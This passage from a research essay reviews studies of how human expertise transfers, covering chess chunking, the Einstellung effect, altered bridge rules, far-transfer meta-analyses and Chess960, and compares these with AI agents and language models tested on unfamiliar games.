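The theory of chunks predicts masters' small advantage in recalling random chess positions. A random position contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and someone who knows more patterns will recognise more of them. In Gobet and Simon's computer simulation, a program got better at recalling random positions as it learned more chunks from real games. Gobet and Simon also considered whether masters simply guess more, but in their experiments masters put down no more wrong pieces than weaker players did.

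The same pattern appears outside chess. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) reviewed studies that used shuffled musical notes, lines of computer code, bridge hands and other material. Experts recalled more than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correction for unpublished weak results. At 0.29, differences in expertise would account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in recall.

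Chunks also depend on where the pieces stand on the board. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) cites experiments in which mirroring a position affected players' recall, even though the pieces kept the same arrangement relative to one another. So human experts, too, can do worse after a change that looks incidental.

### Chess players outside their own openings

Every chess player sometimes has to play an unfamiliar opening, whereas none needs to be good at random boards. *Measuring chess experts' single-use sequence knowledge* estimates from 76,562 games played in 2008 that a master has memorised about 100,000 opening moves. Much of this knowledge is useful only if the game follows the memorised line.

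Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet's *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009) compared expert chess players of similar overall strength who specialised in different openings. Each player recalled positions and solved problems from inside and outside their specialism. On positions from their own openings, they performed at about the level of players one standard deviation stronger in general skill. A standard deviation is about 200 rating points in chess, so if the effect lasted for a whole game, it would raise a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 0.5 to 0.76.

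In unfamiliar positions, the players also considered more alternatives but looked less far into each. In their own openings, they followed a few lines of play a long way ahead. The researchers conclude that how an expert tackles a problem depends more on familiarity with that type of problem than on any general method.

Human players have some control over which openings they play, so their ratings come disproportionately from positions they know. A rating therefore probably overstates how well a player would do if an opponent or an experimenter chose the opening.

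### Bridge with altered rules

In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg reported experiments that changed the rules of a game, which random boards and unfamiliar openings in chess do not. They had expert and novice bridge players compete against a computer under the new rules. In bridge, two pairs of partners first bid for the right to choose the trump suit by promising to win a certain number of tricks, and then play out their cards. Some of the changes were superficial and affected what players saw, while others were deep and affected the structure of the game. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, describes the altered game as having a new bidding procedure.

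The experts had more trouble than the novices adapting to deep changes, while the novices had more trouble with surface changes. The deep changes reduced the experts' lead, but the experts still outperformed the novices in the altered game.

The usual explanation is that practice had made the experts' procedures automatic, so the old procedures kept interfering when the rules called for new ones. This is plausible, but experts also had more useful knowledge to lose. A novice who has never learned to bid well loses little when the bidding changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts fall from 90 points to 70 and novices from 50 to 45. The experts have lost four times as many points, but this could happen without any interference if part of their knowledge had stopped being useful. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare the experts with people who had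 equally good general card skills but had never learned the old rule.

### A familiar solution can hide a better one

Research on the Einstellung effect comes closer to separating them. The effect occurs when a familiar solution comes to mind first and blocks a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. In one that Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, describe, the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then use it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice:

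$$127 - 21 - 3 - 3 = 100$$

Luchins gave people five water-jug puzzles that could all be solved by the same method, followed by two that also had a shortcut. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, for example, both the old method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3) and the shortcut (23 − 3) work. Over 80 per cent of people missed the shortcut. On the next puzzle, which only the shortcut could solve (measuring 25 with jugs of 28, 76 and 3), 64 per cent failed. In a control group that skipped the first five puzzles, only 5 per cent failed.

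People who have solved five puzzles are not experts. In 1990 Pertti Saariluoma applied the same design to chess, where players may have known the familiar method for years. He used smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen so that one of the opponent's own pieces blocks the king's escape. After four problems with this solution, 12 players saw a position that allowed smothered mate and also two shorter wins. Ten of them missed both shorter wins. After practising one of the shorter wins, players saw the position again and found that win but not the other.

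In another experiment, Saariluoma gave six players problems that had a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. They chose the familiar solution 67 per cent of the time and the better one only 11 per cent of the time. A matched group of six saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked. This group found the better solution 69 per cent of the time, so it was not especially hard to find when the familiar one was unavailable.

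Bilalić and colleagues thought Saariluoma's experiments could not settle whether expertise makes people inflexible. Most of the players were not very strong, and he had told them to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which discouraged them from looking for alternatives. The two best players, a master and a grandmaster, had also partly or wholly avoided the effect.

### Measuring the effect in rating points

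For their first experiment, Bilalić and colleagues recruited 34 chess experts, from candidate masters (three standard deviations above the average rated player) to grandmasters (more than five). They showed the experts a position with a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar checkmate in three, and asked them to find the shortest win, with no time limit. Those who missed the three-move win saw the position again with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the shorter win.

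All six grandmasters found the shorter win in the original position, as did three of the six international masters, two of the 11 masters and none of the 11 candidate masters. With the bishop moved, everyone who had missed the shorter win found it. They had the necessary knowledge but could not use it while the familiar solution was available. KataGo's blind spot is similar in this respect, since its evaluation usually becomes accurate again when someone edits the position to break the ring.

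The researchers measured the size of the effect by giving weaker players only the version without the familiar solution. A second experiment repeated the comparison with 36 other experts and four tactical problems. It set a five-minute limit and used the more natural instruction to find the best move. In each row of the table, the experts are about three standard deviations stronger than the players listed beside them.

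| Problem | Experts, familiar solution available | Found the best solution | Weaker players, familiar solution removed | Found the best solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smothered mate | International masters | 50% | Class A | 63% |
| | Masters | 18% | Class B | 13% |
| | Candidate masters | 0% | Class C (average players) | 0% |
| Four tactical problems | Grandmasters and international masters | 92% | Class A | 91% |
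| | Masters | 69% | Class B | 66% |
| | Candidate masters | 35% | Class C (average players) | 47% |

A familiar solution reduced the experts' performance to about the level of players rated three standard deviations, or 600 points, below them. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent would expect to score about 3 points in 100 games.

The tactical problems support this estimate better than the smothered-mate problem does. The smothered-mate problem had only six to 11 players in each group, and where both groups scored zero, the comparison cannot show that they were equal. The second experiment had 12 experts in each group, used more than one problem, and gave nearly the same result.

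Stronger players were less affected. In the second experiment, grandmasters and international masters saw the best move immediately on about half of the problems, while candidate masters did so on only 9 per cent. Stronger players were also better at finding it later. On the three problems where some players saw the best move immediately, the strongest group went on to find it in 11 of the 12 cases where they had initially missed it, compared with 11 of 32 for candidate masters.

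The difficulty of the problem also mattered. All the experts solved a fifth, easier tactical problem despite the familiar alternative, but average players showed the Einstellung effect on it.

Other experts badly underestimated the effect. Twelve of them saw both solutions to the smothered-mate problem and predicted how many players would find the shorter one. They expected 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters to find it, but only 18 per cent of masters and no candidate masters did. People who know a field well evidently predict poorly where their peers will fail, at least once they have seen the answer.

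### Where the players looked

All the players who missed the shorter win said they were looking for something better, and in the first experiment they searched for about as long as those who found it, typically eight or nine seconds. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes an eye-tracking experiment that helps explain why the search failed. A new group of candidate masters saw the smothered-mate position, and none of them found the shorter win. While they believed they were looking for alternatives, their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for smothered mate and spent little time on the squares needed for the shorter win.

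Another group of candidate masters saw only the version without smothered mate. At first they divided their attention about equally between the relevant and irrelevant squares, then focused on the relevant ones shortly before announcing the solution. They took 37 seconds on average, while players who had already struggled with the original version took 78 seconds. Familiarity with an almost identical position slowed those players down.

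The researchers propose that recognising a familiar pattern directs attention to whatever fits it. This usually saves time, but it also leads a player checking a first idea to see mostly evidence in its favour, without noticing that the search has been one-sided.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested the explanation with 17 experts and 17 novices who were active club players. In one problem, a familiar attacking move was good, but there was a better move in a different part of the board. Eight experts and eight novices chose the familiar move, and they kept looking at the part of the board around it throughout. The other nine experts gradually shifted their gaze elsewhere and found the better move.

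In this problem, experts were at least as likely as novices to choose the familiar move. This is compatible with the finding that the very best players resist the effect, since the experts ranged from strong amateurs to players of grandmaster strength and there was only one problem of this type. Looking time is also an imperfect measure of fixation, because some experts who had found the better move looked back briefly at the familiar area to plan how the move would affect the pieces there.

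In three other problems, the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked away from it. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that seeing an idea fail prompts the player to keep searching, whereas a move that is merely second best does not. But one of Bilalić and colleagues' tactical problems had a familiar move that lost by force, and that problem produced the lowest scores of the four. The results may be compatible if a bad move prompts more searching only when the player can easily see why it is bad.

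### Cases in which novices did better

In most of these experiments, experts did less well than usual but no worse than novices on the same problem. A few studies report that experts did worse than novices. Wiley describes a 1991 study by Marchant and colleagues in which expert accountants and novices read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. The experts were less likely than the novices to apply the new information correctly.

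In Wiley's experiments, people saw three words and looked for a fourth that goes with each of them. Given *plate*, *broken* and *shot*, the answer is *glass*, but someone who knows a lot about baseball may think of *home plate* and get stuck on *home*. People who knew more about baseball did worse on problems where baseball suggested a wrong answer.

In a 1995 study, Hecht and Proffitt asked people to judge the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. The surface stays level however the container tilts, but waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than people with less experience of serving drinks. Hecht and Proffitt suggested that the waitresses and bartenders couldn't set aside their usual way of thinking about liquids in glasses, which helps them carry drinks. But in a more controlled replication by Vasta and colleagues in 1997, people with more experience of handling liquids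 did better. The 1995 result is therefore weak evidence that expertise makes people less accurate.

Novices can also outperform experts for reasons unrelated to rigid thinking. Wiley cites research in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses than third-year interns but remembered less of the exact information they had used. The doctors had probably retained what mattered for the diagnosis and forgotten the rest.

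### Does expertise make people inflexible?

Sternberg thought that expertise has costs as well as benefits, because experts can become entrenched in one way of seeing things. Bilalić and colleagues object that many of the studies behind this view tested people outside their expertise. They argue that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game in which nobody is yet an expert. In their view, being an expert at serving drinks does not make a waitress an expert at judging water levels, nor does knowing about baseball make someone an expert at word puzzles.

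They are right that these studies cannot show that experts become inflexible within their own field, though the bridge experiments give some evidence about how far a skill carries over to a changed game. The accountant results are harder to dismiss, since applying a change in tax law is part of an accountant's job. Bilalić and colleagues also discuss a study of bushfire fighters predicting how a fire would spread, which is certainly within their expertise. The experts made opposite predictions depending on the context in which they saw the problem, and only one senior expert avoided the contradiction.

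Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the way to avoid inflexibility is "not less expertise but more". Their results support this within chess, where the strongest players did best. Those players may not have been more flexible in general, however, because they may have known the rarer solutions better. The researchers tried to reduce this difference in knowledge in a third experiment, with 12 players who specialised in the same opening. The players first saw a position in which a standard plan worked, and then one in which a bishop stood on a different square, which ruled the plan out. All 12 solved both. A third position kept the bishop on its new square but moved a knight, which made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and none of the seven weaker players did.

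Most of the players who failed had considered the plan but rejected it. The grandmasters who succeeded were dissatisfied with the alternatives and returned to the plan. The researchers accept that this also depended on knowledge, since the best players evaluated the alternatives more accurately. If grandmasters are flexible because of their chess knowledge, their flexibility in chess is no reason to expect them to be flexible in another field. Separate studies would have to test whether chess skill helps in other subjects.

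### How much of an advantage survives

These experiments mostly measure a loss of advantage, which is different from total failure. Let $E$ and $N$ be the scores of experts and novices under familiar conditions, and $E'$ and $N'$ their scores after the change. Then

$$\text{share of advantage retained} = \frac{E' - N'}{E - N}$$

The share is 1 if experts keep their whole lead, 0 if they fall to the novices' level, and negative if the novices overtake them. For memory of chess positions, Gobet and Simon's figures give about 0.2, since players rated 400 points higher recall only one more piece on a random board, instead of five more. In the invented bridge example, experts lose four times as many points as novices but keep 25 points of a 40-point lead, so the share is 0.62. The accountants' share was negative on the altered tax rule.

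The three-standard-deviation result compares experts on one version of a problem with weaker players on an easier version. Bilalić and colleagues also gave some weaker players the version with the familiar solution. All of them failed the smothered-mate problem, and they did far worse than the candidate masters on the four tactical problems. So the familiar solution hurt the experts' performance badly, but they still did at least as well as weaker players who faced the same position.

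The share retained also has to be read alongside the scores. In the 1973 experiment, the master's advantage disappeared on random boards, where the task was almost impossible for all three players and each placed only two or three pieces. An expert who fell to a novice's level on a task that novices do fairly well would also have a share of zero, but could still do the task.

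## Studies of how far human expertise carries over

The chess and bridge experiments altered a task that the players already knew. For over a century, psychologists have also studied whether skill at one task transfers to others. They call transfer near when the two tasks are similar and far when they are very different. Someone who can drive one car can usually drive another, which is near transfer. If learning Latin made people better at mathematics, that would be far transfer.

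### Why skills often fail to transfer

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published experiments that challenged a popular belief that hard school subjects strengthen the mind in general. In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and then judged other shapes and sizes. They improved less on these than on the rectangles they had practised. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

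The theory predicts that near transfer is common and far transfer rare, but it is hard to apply unless researchers decide in advance what counts as a shared element. *Your move*, a study of chess and mathematics scores, cites an argument that chess shares much with mathematics, including coordinates, diagonals and constant calculation. Only an experiment can show whether children who learn these at a chessboard can use them in a mathematics lesson.

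People often fail to apply a solution they have just learned to a new problem that is closely similar. *Inflexible Knowledge* (Willingham, 2002) describes an experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak with two problems. In one, a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. In the other, a general must capture a fortress, but mines on every road will explode if a large force passes. Both can be solved by sending weak rays or small groups of soldiers from several directions to meet at the target. Only 30 per cent of people who had just learned the solution to one problem solved the other. When the experimenters mentioned that the first problem might help, 90 per cent solved it. Most people could apply the idea, but they had remembered it as specific to the problem in which they learned it.

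Formal teaching doesn't always carry over to new problems. In a well-known puzzle, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are A, 2, X and 3. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 3, and about 20 per cent of undergraduates get it right. Willingham reports that a one-semester logic course covering the relevant rule barely raised this figure. People do much better when the same puzzle is about checking travellers' vaccinations.

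### Training in chess, music and memory

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) summarises three meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) of experiments on children and young adolescents. The children learned chess or music, or practised exercises for working memory, the ability to hold and use information briefly. Researchers then compared their school results and cognitive test scores with those of a control group. According to *Your move*, the chess analysis covered 24 studies, with 2,788 young people who learned chess and 2,433 who did not.

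A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active one takes up some other new activity. The difference matters a great deal, since children who start something new may try harder on the tests because they are excited or expect to improve. Only an active control group accounts for this. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Training | What the tests measured | All studies | Passive control groups | Active control groups |
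|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | School subjects and cognitive ability | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | School subjects and cognitive ability | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | School subjects and cognitive ability | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory | Other memory tasks | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |

An effect of 0.34 means that the average child who learned chess did better than about 63 per cent of the control group. Music training had an effect of only 0.03 when compared with active controls, so the average trained child did better than 51 per cent of them, which is hardly different from no effect. Music and memory training could still have small benefits, since their 95 per cent confidence intervals reach 0.12 and 0.15. But memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by almost the same amount with either type of control group, as the common-elements theory would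 predict for near transfer.

The evidence on chess is weaker than the evidence on music and memory because only one of the chess studies had an active control group. *Your move* cites the average of 0.34 as a sign that chess skills do transfer to school subjects. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* objects that almost all the studies behind this average were too poorly designed to support any firm conclusion. The objection seems right, since the music and memory effects mostly disappeared when researchers used better controls, but it means the true effect of chess is uncertain, not that it is zero.

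Later reviews have mostly strengthened the case against far transfer. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, conclude that cognitive training produces no far transfer overall, with little or no true variation between types of training. If so, the occasional promising result is more likely to be due to chance or a flaw in the study than to be evidence that one kind of training works. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* pooled six earlier meta-analyses and found a small gain in working memory itself, so near transfer also occurs in adults.

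Most of these experiments don't test the effects of practising for decades, as chess masters do. Sala and Gobet focused on children because their abilities are still developing and should be easier to improve. The lack of far transfer in children is therefore stronger evidence against it, but a course of lessons is still a tiny fraction of a master's training.

### Why chess players score higher on intelligence tests

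People who play chess score about half a standard deviation higher on tests of cognitive ability than people who don't, according to Sala and Gobet. Stronger players also tend to score higher than weaker ones. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with a total of 1,779 people and found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and four broad abilities, including short-term memory and fluid reasoning (the ability to solve new problems).

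Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in chess skill that differences in ability account for, which is about 6 per cent. The correlation also shows how little chess skill reveals about a particular person. If the relationship is linear, a player two standard deviations above average in chess skill should on average be 0.48 standard deviations above average in fluid reasoning:

$$0.24 \times 2 = 0.48$$

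The difference is about 7 points on an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. Among adults, the correlation with fluid reasoning was 0.11, which would reduce the difference to about 3 points.

These correlations could exist even if chess did not improve anyone's reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 children score above average on a reasoning test and 1,000 score below. In the higher group, 200 take up chess and 100 of them are still playing ten years later. In the lower group, 100 take it up and 25 are still playing. Of the 125 long-term players, 80 per cent come from the higher group, although chess has not changed anyone's score. Because of this kind of selection, Sala and Gobet rely on experiments for evidence of transfer. They conclude that abler people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

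Selection can also hide a connection between ability and skill. Most people who reach a high level have some combination of ability and practice, so those with less of one may have needed more of the other. In one group of elite young players, IQ and chess skill correlated at −0.51. This group largely explains why Burgoyne and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.10 for full-scale IQ, which was not statistically significant. Excluding the group raises the average to 0.24.

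The correlation with fluid reasoning was weaker among players with official rankings (0.14) than among those without (0.32). Skilled players may come to rely on knowledge of chess instead of general reasoning. The ranked players also differed less in skill, with an average standard deviation of 148 rating points instead of the usual 200, and a narrower range makes any correlation look smaller. A standard correction for this raises 0.14 to only about 0.19. Age may account for some of the remaining difference, because all the adult players were ranked and most of the young ones were not.

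### Chess960, a mild change to a familiar game

Chess960, also called Fischer Random or Freestyle Chess, shows what happens when experts play a slightly different game. It shuffles the pieces behind the pawns before each game but otherwise keeps the rules of chess. ChessBase's *Quantifying complexity in Chess960* explains that the bishops must start on squares of opposite colours, the king must start between the rooks, and Black's pieces must mirror White's. There are 16 ways to place the bishops. The queen can then go on any of six squares, and the knights can occupy two of the remaining five in ten ways. The king and rooks have only one possible order on the last three squares, so the number of starting positions is

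$$16 \times 6 \times 10 = 960$$

Chess960 has 960 possible starting positions, including the ordinary one. Marc Barthelemy studied all 960 and found the ordinary position statistically typical. Players therefore face much the same kind of game but lose most of the benefit of the openings they have memorised.

The best players of ordinary chess are also the best at Chess960. *Magnus Carlsen Hits 2900 As Freestyle Chess Introduces New Ratings* (TarjeiJS, 2025) describes the first rating list for classical-length Chess960 games, which covered 578 players. Magnus Carlsen, Hikaru Nakamura and Fabiano Caruana were the top three, in the same order as on the ordinary classical list. Some players lower down had very different ranks on the two lists. Gukesh Dommaraju, the reigning world champion in ordinary chess, was 26th, 21 places below his classical rank.

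The list probably makes the two games look more alike than they are. Carlsen started with a rating of 2830 and then gained 79 points, which suggests that the organisers based players' initial ratings on their ordinary ones. If so, a player with few Chess960 games would keep roughly the same place whatever their skill at the new game. Actual results are better evidence. Carlsen won all nine of his games at a large open Chess960 tournament in 2025, and ChessBase's *Carlsen's 21st official world title* (2026) reports that he narrowly beat Caruana to win the 2026 world championship.

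There is less evidence about ordinary players. *Correspondence Chess Ratings and Chess960* (2012) informally examined 488 correspondence games and found that the higher-rated player had some advantage. The ratings appeared to come from ordinary chess. However, correspondence players have days to think and may use computers, so their results are weak evidence of unaided skill. On transfer in the other direction, the Lichess user piazzai analysed 1.3 million games on the site and found that playing Chess960 made practically no difference to people's results in ordinary chess.

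Better ratings may soon be available. ChessBase's *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026* (2026) reports that chess's governing body has approved plans for a separate Chess960 rating system. But ratings are relative, so they would not show a loss of skill that affected every grandmaster equally. Researchers could measure that loss by using a strong chess program to assess the quality of the same players' moves in standard chess and Chess960.

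Tests of neural networks in Chess960 have given mixed results. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network rated 2054 in fast games of ordinary chess on Lichess, but only 1539 in Chess960 against other programs. By the Elo formula, a player rated 515 points below an opponent should score about 5 points in 100 games. The study concludes that the change was too large for the network to handle.

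Another network, described in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), lost 63 per cent of its Chess960 games on Lichess and 35 per cent of its very fast games of ordinary chess. The higher loss rate is no evidence that it played Chess960 worse, because its opponents there had higher ratings, averaging 2041 compared with 1572 in the ordinary games. The Elo formula, after allowing for opponents and draws, puts the network's performance at about 1890 in Chess960 and 1530 in ordinary chess. Lichess rates the two games separately, so these figures don't show that it played Chess960 better.

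### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Research on professional judgement helps explain which parts of an expert's skill should carry over to a new setting. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick decisions usually worked, yet they largely agreed. Both thought people could trust an expert's intuition if the environment was regular enough for the available cues to predict what would happen, and if the expert had spent a long time learning those cues with prompt, clear feedback.

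Klein's fire commanders seldom compared options. They recognised a type of fire and took the first action that seemed likely to work. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could sometimes recognise an infection before blood tests detected it. But experts' long-term political forecasts were poor, and simple statistical formulas often matched or beat the predictions of clinical psychologists. This contrast fits the two conditions well, because fires and infections have early signs that recur from case to case, whereas events far in the future may have no reliable signs to learn. However, much of the evidence about commanders and nurses came from interviews about past cases, and people may remember their successes better than their mistakes.

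Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts can feel just as confident when these conditions do not hold. People may be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another without knowing where their skill ends. An auditor, for instance, may be good at reading accounts but bad at noticing signs of fraud.

Both conditions have to hold for the particular kind of position as well as for the game as a whole. Go seems to meet them almost perfectly, since its rules never change and every game has a clear result, but KataGo confidently misjudged large rings of stones, which were rare in its self-play games. A chess master may have the same problem in the opening of a Chess960 game with an unusual starting position, but can rely on intuition again once the pieces reach more familiar squares.

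### Routine experts, adaptive experts and entrenchment

In *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986), Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki proposed a distinction between routine and adaptive experts. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can change them or invent new ones when conditions change. Hatano and Inagaki thought people were more likely to become adaptive experts if their task varied and mistakes did little enough harm that they could experiment.

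Hatano's research on the abacus found a clear example of narrow skill. Experts who calculated with an imagined abacus could remember unusually long strings of digits, but they were no better than other people at remembering letters or the names of fruit. Inagaki found evidence of adaptive expertise in young children who had raised goldfish, who could use what they had learned to make sensible predictions about a frog, an animal they had not raised. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not choose which children would raise goldfish, and children who kept them may already have been more interested in animals.

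Research on physics expertise also suggests that experts can organise their knowledge more usefully. Willingham describes a study by Michelene Chi and colleagues in which people sorted physics problems into groups. Novices grouped the problems by the objects involved, such as springs or inclined planes, while experts grouped them by principle, such as the conservation of energy. Grouping problems by principle should help experts recognise a familiar principle in an unfamiliar problem, but the study tested only sorting and did not extend beyond physics.

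Erik Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the Trade-off between Expertise and Flexibility*, argued that expertise can also make people less able to adapt. As people learn more about a field, their beliefs about it become more connected. Changing one belief then means changing many others, so their understanding of the field becomes hard to revise, which Dane called cognitive entrenchment. He expected it to be weaker among experts who work in changing conditions or pay attention to tasks outside their field.

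Dane's paper is a theoretical argument based on earlier research, including work like the bridge and Einstellung experiments. Entrenchment could explain the bridge experts' trouble with new rules, but so could a simple loss of useful knowledge. Willingham, by contrast, expects knowledge to become more flexible as people acquire more of it. Dane and Willingham could both be right if the variety of an expert's practice matters more than the amount. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to varied or repetitive practice and follow them until they became experts. A similar experiment is easy to do with machines, and the CoinRun agents that trained on more levels did better on new ones.

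### What a human champion brings to the game

A human chess champion can hold a conversation, read a contract and learn a new card game from a short explanation. If far transfer is as rare as the training experiments suggest, chess contributed little to these abilities, and champions acquired them as other people do, mostly by growing up, going to school and dealing with everyday life. Someone who infers from a championship that the winner has these abilities will almost always be right, but they would almost always be right about a person who had never played chess, too.

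Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the difference between people and machines clearer. Let $C$ mean that a player has some ability outside the game, and $W$ that the player wins a championship:

$$\frac{P(C \mid W)}{P(\text{not } C \mid W)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(W \mid C)}{P(W \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds that the player has the ability before anyone sees the result. The second measures how strongly the win indicates that ability. Suppose that 95 per cent of adults have the ability, which makes the odds 19 to 1, and that people who have it are one and a half times as likely to become champions. The win then raises the probability from 95 to about 97 per cent. If only one narrow agent in 1,000 has the ability, an equally informative win raises the probability from 0.1 to only about 0.15 per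 cent. These invented numbers show how the same victory can justify very different beliefs about the winner.

A narrow agent's success at one task may not be evidence of any other ability. Chollet argues that skill in humans is good evidence of general ability, but this argument does not apply to machines. Even for people, the evidence is limited, because Burgoyne and colleagues' analysis found only small correlations between chess skill and cognitive ability. Winning a chess championship shows that a person has the ordinary abilities needed to learn chess, but it is only weak evidence that those abilities are exceptional. KataGo learned Go from self-play without learning to read or converse, so its victories are no reason to think it can do either.

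This difference also matters when the game changes. A grandmaster who has never played Chess960 can read how castling works from an unfamiliar starting position and use the rule in the next game. The grandmaster learned to read long before becoming an expert, and can rely on reading when chess knowledge is not enough. A network that takes in only board positions can't do this, however well it plays. A system that learned language before the game might be able to, so estimates of its chances of adapting should take that earlier training into account.

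## People and AI systems given the same unfamiliar games

The experiments on human experts and those on game-playing agents changed different things and scored the results differently. We therefore can't conclude that a chess player who keeps a fifth of an advantage over weaker players has lost more than a Freeway agent that keeps half of its attainable skill.

A shared test gives people and AI systems the same game, which neither has practised, with fixed instructions, playing time and scoring. Most of the AI systems in recent tests are general-purpose models that learned from huge amounts of text and images before being given a game. Like human players, and unlike KataGo, they bring knowledge from elsewhere to the game.

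### How much people rely on what they already know

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much that knowledge helps people. The researchers built a simple game in which a small figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and opens a door. Players knew only that they should use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible. The researchers then redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout or the shortest route to the door. They recruited 120 players online for each version, and nobody played more than one version.

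| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 |
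| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Hiding all the cues made the game take about 11 times as long. That figure probably understates the difficulty, because many players gave up before finishing and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep others going. By contrast, turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time only to about 3 minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had a similar effect. People coped fairly well with a changed rule or control as long as they could still see what everything was.

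Dubey and colleagues also tested whether the redrawn games were simply harder to process visually. They trained a learning agent with no prior knowledge on a smaller version of the game, because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could support the figure made no significant difference to the agent, so these changes slowed people down mostly because they could no longer use what they already knew. The agent did need nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attributed to its convolutional network.

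In another small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures, while the agent needed about 4 million either way. Even with unfamiliar textures, people still knew that games have goals and that pressing left usually moves a figure left.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In one last game, a robot stood near a princess, with hidden rewards in the empty space around them. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. This resembles the Einstellung effect in chess, except that the players' familiar idea came from video games in general.

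### Playing well, learning and remembering

A good score in an unfamiliar game can come from three abilities. A player may do well at once because earlier knowledge happens to fit, may start badly and learn during the session, or may remember lessons from a previous session. Let $s_1$ be a player's score on the first attempt, $s_n$ the score at the end of the session, and $s'$ the score at the start of the next one. Then

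$$\text{learning} = s_n - s_1 \qquad\qquad \text{share kept} = \frac{s' - s_1}{s_n - s_1}$$

Suppose one player improves from 10 points to 16 in one session and starts the next at 13. This player has gained 6 points and kept half of the gain. Another player who scores 16 every time has learned nothing, but both players have the same final score in the first session, so that score alone can't distinguish them.

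Language models have particular trouble remembering what they learn during a game. In normal use, a model's network doesn't change as it plays, so anything it learns has to stay in the text it is working from, which has a maximum length. In a long game, the software around the model, called its harness, usually replaces older text with a summary (compaction) or lets the model keep notes. The harness also determines what the model sees and which tools it can use.

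Few tests have been designed to measure improvement with experience. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues introduced a benchmark for it in *Continual Learning Bench* (June 2026) because they thought no high-quality one existed.

### Two minutes with a new game

The broadest comparison is *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which is based on 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the online game shop Steam. A language model wrote a simplified version of each game, and the researchers played it and asked for corrections until it worked properly. They then recruited 106 people online, who each played ten of the games once, for two minutes per game.

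Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played the same games for the same amount of game time. The harness paused the game every second so the model could choose its next actions. The model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and a scratchpad for notes. The best model averaged 8.5 per cent of the median human score. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as people because they spent time thinking.

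The models' scores varied widely between games. On 30 to 40 per cent of the games, they scored less than 1 per cent of the human median. On most of the others they reached 10 to 30 per cent, and on a few easy ones they beat the median person. Ying and colleagues used a geometric mean, which gives great weight to very low scores, so the overall result depends heavily on the games where the models did worst. A model that scored 30 on two-thirds of the games and 1 on the rest would have a geometric mean of about 10, although its ordinary average would be about 20.

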